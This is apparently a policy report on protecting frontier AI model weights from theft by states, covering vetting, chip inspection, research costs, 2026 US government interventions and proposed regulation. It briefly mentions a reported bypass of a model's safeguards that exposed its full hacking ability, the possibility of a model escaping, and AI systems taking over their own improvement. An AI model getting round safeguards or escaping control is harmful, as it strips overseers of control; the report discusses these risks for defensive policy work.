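Perhaps 50 people need hands-on access to an enclave, while 1,000 know something valuable about how the company trains its models. At 10 clearances a month, vetting the smaller group takes five months and the larger one more than eight years. A company that wants to protect both the enclave and the training knowledge has to expand its vetting capacity, accept lighter checks for most researchers, or divide projects so that few people understand the whole.

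Securing a model's weights is still useful even if the ideas behind it leak. A thief who has only the method still needs the data, the chips and months of training, and may fail, while one who has the weights can start using the model the same day. If the sudden ability is hacking, defenders use those months to fix security flaws. The months may matter even more for automated research, because the original developer's model is improving its successor in the meantime, so the gap the thief has to close keeps growing.

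### Whether a top state can be kept out for years

The experts RAND interviewed in 2024 disagreed about whether a company can defend weights against top states while thousands of chips read them every second and researchers and other AI systems send the model work. Nothing since has settled the question. Nevo writes that no existing facility or security plan lets a company make full use of a frontier model and also defend it against a top state's priority operations. A company would have a good chance of protecting weights that it only stored, locked in a vault with no cables.

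The outgoing data cap is a good argument that the defence can succeed. It doesn't depend on finding every software flaw, so it can hold against hackers years ahead of public knowledge. But a state that can't extract the weights over the network will turn to people and hardware components instead. The draft allows large transfers between enclaves on encrypted drives, which people have to carry. It concedes that private vetting is inherently limited and that companies may need the government's help. It also questions whether long-distance links between sites can be secured at all and whether a company's certification of its own buildings means much, though its plan relies on both.

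Chips are the other weak point, because someone who alters a chip during manufacture can install a back door that bypasses every other protection. The draft asks companies to test a sample of chips before accepting them. If a spy has altered 1% of the chips in a very large order, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including an altered one. If the spy has altered only 0.1%, the chance falls to 10%. In either case, the inspectors still have to recognise the alteration.

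A model may keep its lead over freely available ones for less than a year. With a 10% yearly chance of theft, a company has a 92% chance of keeping one model safe for nine months. The company's defences have to last longer, because a spy who gets in and remains undetected can take each new model as it appears. At the same 10% yearly rate, the chance that a spy has got in within three years is 27%. Searching for intruders and replacing compromised equipment are therefore as important as keeping people out.

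The sceptics are probably right that no company can guarantee to keep its weights safe from a state for years. The draft aims only for security that could "plausibly thwart" the strongest operations. That would still help a good deal if it forced a state to recruit an insider or compromise a factory, since either takes time, risks exposure and may work only once. The pessimistic case would be much stronger if companies had already tried all these measures and failed, but none has.

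### The cost to research speed

Rosen told the Financial Times that companies would need to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control of their suppliers and restrict what employees can see. Mehta reports that such measures could slow model development. Large training runs could be affected most, because developers may want to spread a run across several data centres, but the draft keeps each enclave in one building and requires large transfers between enclaves to travel on physical drives. Thiergart and colleagues mention training in which the sites exchange updates once a day, but they call it speculative and accept that training across sites may be infeasible.

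Keeping the weights in an enclave would also slow safety research. People who study a model's internal workings often choose each experiment after seeing the result of the last, and in an enclave they would have to test and sign each program before running it. A company could reduce the delay by approving a flexible set of research tools in advance, but a thief could misuse any tool that can inspect the weights.

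Whether the slowdown is worth it depends on how much theft the extra security prevents. Suppose a company is six months ahead of a rival that would use the model less carefully, and a theft would erase the lead. If the extra security slows the company's research by 10% for a year, the lead shrinks to 4.8 months. The table shows the largest slowdown the company could accept without reducing its expected lead at the end of that year. The chances of theft are invented.

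| Yearly chance of theft now | With stronger security | Largest slowdown worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 2.6% |
| 30% | 25% | 3.3% |
| 30% | 5% | 13% |
| 50% | 5% | 24% |

In the second row, the sceptics are right and states get through despite strict security. The company then loses more of its lead than it protects, unless the measures barely slow research. In the third row, the same company should accept a slowdown four times as large as in the second. Whether strict security can stop states therefore matters more to this decision than fairly large differences in how much the measures slow people down. The calculation counts only the company's lead, and the acceptable slowdown would be larger if the calculation included the harm a stolen model could do to everyone else.

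Preparing SL5 security would disrupt AI development much less than using it. Nevo argues that developing the tools doesn't in itself slow AI progress, because a company can leave them switched off until a model needs them. Building a separate facility would also disrupt researchers little. But preparation would take money and skilled security staff that the company could have used elsewhere. The pilot sites would cost less than full-scale facilities but would only run finished models, so they could protect one dangerous model but wouldn't give its developer a secure place to train the next.

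## 2026: Governments intervene and plans for a larger state role

Between June and September 2026, the US government set up a pre-release review of leading models, forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to limit a launch. Most of these steps controlled who could use a model. The government's only direct offer of help with weight security was one paragraph of a presidential memorandum.

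### The June order and memorandum

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the NSA uses classified tests to decide how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies. It can then give officials access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and work with the officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but industry representatives argued that this would slow releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Taking part is voluntary, and the order rules out using these provisions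 to require licenses.

The order lists protection against theft among its aims but sets no security level for developers. It could help them indirectly through a new clearinghouse, where agencies and companies coordinate finding and fixing software flaws that a thief could use against a developer.

The review could also create a new risk. The Congressional Research Service warned that hackers might target federal systems that hold sensitive details of many models. The order requires that whatever developers share be protected from hackers and insiders, but it leaves open whether officials query a model on the developer's servers or receive a copy. Querying is much safer for the weights because it doesn't create a second copy that could be stolen.

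Three days later, Trump signed the memorandum containing the offer of help, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It replaced Biden's memorandum of October 2024 and is mostly about getting AI to soldiers and intelligence officers faster. But it also directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the NSA and the director of national intelligence to partner with willing companies within 120 days, by 3 October, to help secure the most advanced AI. The agencies may share intelligence about threats, help vet staff, run joint exercises, support security research and strengthen data centres.

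That covers much of what Ladish wanted from the government in 2024. However, every item on the list is optional, so the agencies could meet the deadline with a few briefings. They also don't have to publish their agreements, so outsiders may never learn which companies accepted help or how much safer it made them.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites reports that an American company had warned officials about a way around the models' safeguards. The method reportedly gave users the models' full hacking ability. Anthropic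 couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The reasons for the letter are disputed. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that the administration may have been punishing a company it had been feuding with over military uses of AI. Outsiders had little evidence for judging these explanations because the government had not published the letter when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* examined it. The head of the export control bureau later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the action and that no such review was required,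 S&P Global (2026) reported.

On 26 June, Lutnick let approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. He wrote in his letter that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored both models the next day.

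The legal basis was new in two ways. Mayer Brown explains that the Commerce Department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The department also treated use of the model over the internet as an export, although it had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if nobody transferred the underlying technology. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked that power. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter.

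The letter did nothing to make the weights harder to steal, since they stayed on Anthropic's servers while the models were offline. Keeping foreign employees away from the models for two weeks may have excluded a potential thief, but also engineers who protect the weights. Even an export control written specifically for weights would mainly stop a company from sending them abroad openly, because spies would not seek a licence.

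### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

On the day Lutnick eased the first restrictions, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 and gave it only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it was doing this at the government's request, but it did not want this kind of process to "become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). Twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

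The delay may have given some defenders a head start, but it did not protect the weights. It may have made them a more attractive target, because a thief gains more from stealing a model that few people can use. A government that restricts a release should also check that the weights are secure enough to withstand more attempts at theft. Nothing published about the June interventions mentions such a check.

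The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework for reviewing models in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026, in Lawfare) notes that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers, who may read it or whether a developer can still share a model with foreign governments. Limits on sharing could affect testing by Britain's AI Security Institute. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The administration was still refusing to release any in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

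Some secrecy is reasonable, because developers could train models to do well or badly on the government's hacking tests if it published them. But rules about who makes a decision, how long it takes and how a company can appeal would be of little use to a thief, and publishing them would let companies plan their releases and security.

Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which argues that the review is now voluntary in name only. He thinks OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 knowing what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar conclusion on the day of the GPT-5.6 announcement.

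### Control over release and protection of weights

Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that on 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

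The table separates what each step did about release or use from what it did for weights.

| Step in 2026 | Release or use | Protection of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | Early government access to models that are good at hacking | Indirect, through faster repair of software flaws |
| Memorandum, 5 June | Faster adoption by national security agencies | Direct help for companies that want it |
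| Letter to Anthropic, 12 June | Withdrawal of two models | None |
| Limited launch of GPT-5.6, 26 June | Government role in choosing the first users | None |
| Framework, August | Terms for reviewing new models | Impossible to judge while it is secret |
| Accord, 29 September | Internal controls and audits | Possible, if companies include it |

The obvious civilian body to set security standards in the US is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that Trump ordered agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", and that they have done so unevenly. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre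 as industry's main government contact for testing commercial systems and for research on securing them.

The centre has less authority than this suggests. The June order lets the NSA decide which models to cover, while NIST, the centre's parent agency, only has to be consulted. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House had reined in the testing unit. It would be sensible for CAISI to write standards that any auditor can apply and for the NSA to contribute what it knows about how states steal secrets.

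On 3 November, China's economic planning agency also said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). Such standards could cover training and internal use, which the American review largely does not cover. They would do little for weight security where Chinese companies publish their weights, but could matter for the models they keep closed. China and the United States also have a new hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in November. It could help if a model escaped, but a country is unlikely to use it to admit stealing one.

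### What other dangerous industries can teach

Governments already make private companies protect things that thieves or terrorists want. In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared seven American systems for enforcing security standards, including those for the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries, and interviewed experts from government, industry and cybersecurity. The bodies that set up these systems believed that market forces alone would not produce enough security.

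Regulators have done this differently in the three industries. The nuclear regulator defines the attackers a power plant must be able to repel, then tests the plant's guards with mock assaults. The federal programme against chemical terrorism sorted sites into tiers by risk and let each site choose measures that met its standards. Congress let the programme's legal authority lapse in July 2023, which ended the government's power to enforce those standards. In health care, the rules for protecting electronic patient records leave organisations some choice of measures, and regulators often investigate after a complaint or a reported breach.

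Frontier AI is most like the nuclear case because there are few enough companies for inspectors to visit them all, and a single theft could do great harm. Waiting for a reported breach would work badly because a state could copy the weights without anyone noticing. The chemical programme's lapse is a warning for companies too, because a developer needs rules that last at least as long as it takes to build a secure data centre.

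Mitch and colleagues found that compliance depends on four elements: leadership and institutional capacity, security requirements, verification, and enforcement. If one is weak, fewer companies comply and gaps in security become more common. They then sketched four approaches for AI and judged how each would perform.

| Approach | Who must take part | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
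|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | All developers of high-risk models | High | High | High |
| Approval to sell to the government | Companies that want federal business | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Companies that volunteer | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Companies that volunteer | Low | Low | Low |

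By these categories, the June memorandum belongs in the last row and the Pentagon's planned security standards for the AI it buys belong in the second. The letter to Anthropic doesn't fit any row. It was forceful enforcement, but Anthropic had no published requirement to meet beforehand and no agreed test to show compliance.

The ratings are judgements about imagined systems, and the highest one assumes a capable regulator. Only the first approach aims to protect against states, and RAND's design for it relies on government teams that try to break in. A regulator without such teams could impose the high burden and still not know whether companies were secure.

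### The four elements applied to weights

Suppose in January 2027 a company plans to train a model that it expects to automate much of its research. The outline below adapts RAND's government-enforced approach to this case. The dates and deadlines are invented.

| Element | What the company and government would do |
|---|---|
| Leadership and capacity | A civilian office in the Commerce Department runs the system, with its own inspectors and a multi-year budget. The NSA lends it attack teams. |
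| Requirements | The company registers the model before training, and its forecast puts the model in the top tier. It must reach SL3 before training starts and SL4 by June 2030. It must order the chips by March 2027 and start the building by June 2027. |
| Verification | Inspectors check the orders, the site and the staff records. NSA teams try to steal a decoy file every three months. |
| Enforcement | If the company misses a date, it has 60 days to correct the problem. Rising fines follow, and then an order to store the weights offline. |

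The early dates are the most important part. If the company hasn't ordered the chips by March 2027, inspectors will learn of the delay more than three years before the SL4 deadline, without waiting for a test to reveal a dangerous ability. Even under this outline, a model trained in 2028 could have only SL3 protection for as long as two and a half years, so the office might require the company to limit where it runs the model until the new site is ready.

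Failed break-ins are only weak evidence of security, so the decoy exercises would take years to reassure anyone. After four failures in a year, the NSA's chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence. After 12 failures over three years, it could still be as high as 22%. Inspectors would also need to examine the design and find out why each attack failed.

Better verification also reduces the fine needed to deter delay. Suppose the company can save $300 million by putting off the work for a year. If inspectors have a 60% chance of noticing, the fine must exceed $500 million to make the delay unprofitable. If they have a 95% chance, a fine of $316 million is enough.

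The final penalty should protect the weights as well as punish the company. RAND's list includes suspending a company's operations, but that alone would leave the weights on its servers. Ordering the company to store the weights offline removes most of the danger and gives it a strong reason to finish the required security work.

RAND also recommends matching requirements to each organisation's risk and capacity, but risk and capacity can conflict. A small company with an outdated model should face light requirements, but one with a frontier model needs the same protection as a large company because its weights are just as valuable to a thief. The government could resolve this by offering the small company space at a secure site instead of a lower standard.

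### What to prepare before a crisis

The events of June showed that governments improvise slowly. After Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 on 12 June, approved operators of critical infrastructure waited two weeks for permission to use it. A similar delay would be too long for a company that discovers a spy near its model weights, because it needs help within hours.

LawAI, a legal research organisation, has called for mandatory incident reporting, more insight into internal deployments, and clearly defined government powers before the next major incident.

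| Preparation | Who proposes it | What exists in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared staff | Mitch and colleagues; Thiergart and colleagues | Agencies may help companies vet people |
| Threat briefings | Mitch and colleagues | Agencies may share intelligence; a public warning about distillation |
| Agreed triggers | LawAI, in general terms | A classified threshold for hacking; companies' own thresholds |
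| Government red teams | Nevo; Mitch and colleagues | Agencies may run joint exercises |
| Secure sites | Nevo and the Institute for Progress | An order to plan high-security computing for government use |
| Legal basis | Center for American Progress | Help for willing companies; disputed export controls |
| Civilian oversight | Center for American Progress | Ordinary hearings and lawsuits; no dedicated law |

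Company staff need clearances before an agency can give them a classified briefing. A company should have enough cleared people to cover security, engineering and senior management at any hour. American clearances generally go only to citizens, so the company also needs a way to give foreign engineers usable instructions without revealing the underlying intelligence.

A useful trigger names an event, a response and a deadline. For example, if a company finds an intruder in a system adjacent to the one holding the weights, the NSA could join the investigation within 24 hours. If the company forecasts that a model will automate the company's research within 18 months, the agencies could brief the company within a week and test its defences within two months. The NSA's existing threshold would not cover the second case because it concerns only hacking.

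Companies must also be able to ask for help safely. After what happened to Anthropic in June, a developer might fear that officials would ban its model if it admitted a weakness, and so might hide the weakness from the people best able to fix it. An agreement could reduce this fear by keeping a company's security disclosures from the officials who decide on releases, unless the public is in immediate danger.

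The offer of joint exercises also needs to be more specific, because red-teaming a model for dangerous answers doesn't test whether anyone can steal its weights. A partnership agreement should state that the government's team will carry out test attacks on the company's networks, buildings and staff, and should give the team legal permission to do so.

The government's planned computing sites could be valuable in an emergency, but they are meant for agencies' own work. To use one, a company would need to agree in advance with the government on who controls the weights there. For example, the government could guard the building while the company holds the decryption keys. Officials then couldn't run the model alone, and a corrupt employee couldn't simply carry the weights out of the building.

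Companies can accept most of this help voluntarily under present law, but compelling them to accept it is harder. One critic argued in Just Security that courts would immediately block a mandatory permit system not authorized by statute. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, adds that nobody knows whether weights count as speech, and that any licensing of them should include constitutional protections either way. The speech problem is most serious for developers who want to publish their weights. A law requiring a company to guard weights it already keeps secret would be easier to defend.

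### Amodei's proposals for law

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for binding regulation shortly before the government acted against his company. He argued in a June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that transparency laws were no longer enough, and he proposed a system modelled on aircraft regulation. Outside experts would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computation for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable.

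He also wanted developers to meet strong standards for protecting their weights, test their defences regularly and work with the government against the most capable attackers. These requirements would improve weight security more than the rest of the proposal, because they apply to anyone who develops an advanced model, whatever the tests find and whether or not the company releases it. But "strong" could mean SL3 or SL5. Anthropic's own security was at or just below SL3 in December, so a law requiring SL4 would demand much more than the company had achieved.

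In his November essay, Amodei went further and proposed five principles for legislation:

- requirements to assess risks
- testing and auditing
- evaluators who work inside companies with access like an employee's
- speed limits that prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement
- measures to control the pace of frontier development.

None of the five is specifically about weight security, but several would affect it. Evaluators inside a company could see whether staff follow the security rules, which METR could not check when it reviewed Anthropic's written report. The company would have to vet these evaluators like its own staff.

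Speed limits would give security teams more time, though perhaps less than it seems. In the earlier example of 3 months' warning and 30 months of building, halving the pace of progress would double the warning to 6 months but shorten the gap only from 27 months to 24. A slower pace helps much more if companies also start the work that takes longest before the warning comes.

### Arbitrary power and regulatory capture

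Amodei wanted his proposed power to block models to cover only the four dangers and to include protection against political favouritism. Critics of the administration's approach think the central problem is how to prevent such favouritism. The James Madison Institute warned that when a company needs permission to release its product, an administration can extract concessions from it, including over its models' output. Conner gave the example of a president who secretly lets one political party use a new model before an election and denies it to the other.

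Weight security rules are less open to this kind of abuse because an official who can only require better protection for the weights can't decide who uses the model or what it outputs. But a hostile inspector could still fault a company the president dislikes for something overlooked at other companies. Published standards, written reasons and a right of appeal would make this harder, and none of them requires the government to reveal a company's defences.

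Others fear that companies will control the regulator instead. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that strict requirements could create barriers for small firms, and large developers might welcome that. Anthropic promised substantial financial support for its proposals, so legislators have good reason to ask whether the details favour it. They can ask independent experts to write the security standard and make the largest developers pay most inspection costs. RAND's option of certification by an industry body seems most vulnerable to company control, because companies would help write the rules they have to meet.

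The present arrangement has both weaknesses. Companies negotiate privately with officials, and the public can't see what either side gets. Another writer in Just Security praised the June order for creating a government test of dangerous hacking ability but argued that the review should be mandatory. A law would at least force the government to state its powers openly, so the objection to arbitrary power supports legislation more than it supports the present arrangement.

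### The Congress that sits from January 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. These could reveal the secret framework without any new law. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), an analysis in the newsletter Transformer, strong legislation is now much more likely but would still need Trump's signature. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both houses.

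Several bills offer starting points, though any that don't pass before the old Congress ends must be reintroduced. A bill before the House Science Committee (2026) would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST. The Office of Representative Lieu's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) also has a section on the existing centre. A centre created by law is harder for a president to sideline. Conner points to two other bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at broader rules. He would let a president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote to overturn the decision.

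Congress may find it easier to pass funding for security than a power to block models. Trump has already told agencies to help companies protect their weights and to plan secure computing sites, but both depend on available funds. Congress could pay for vetting, attack teams and a first secure site through the ordinary budget, or add security requirements to the annual defence act, as it did for 2026. Trump would have less reason to veto funding for his own instructions than a bill creating a new regulator.

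A binding security standard would probably take longer. If Congress passed one in December 2027 and officials needed a year to write the detailed rules, a company that waited for the rules before starting a 30-month building project would finish in June 2031. Congress could shorten the delay by putting the first deadlines for chips and buildings in the law itself.
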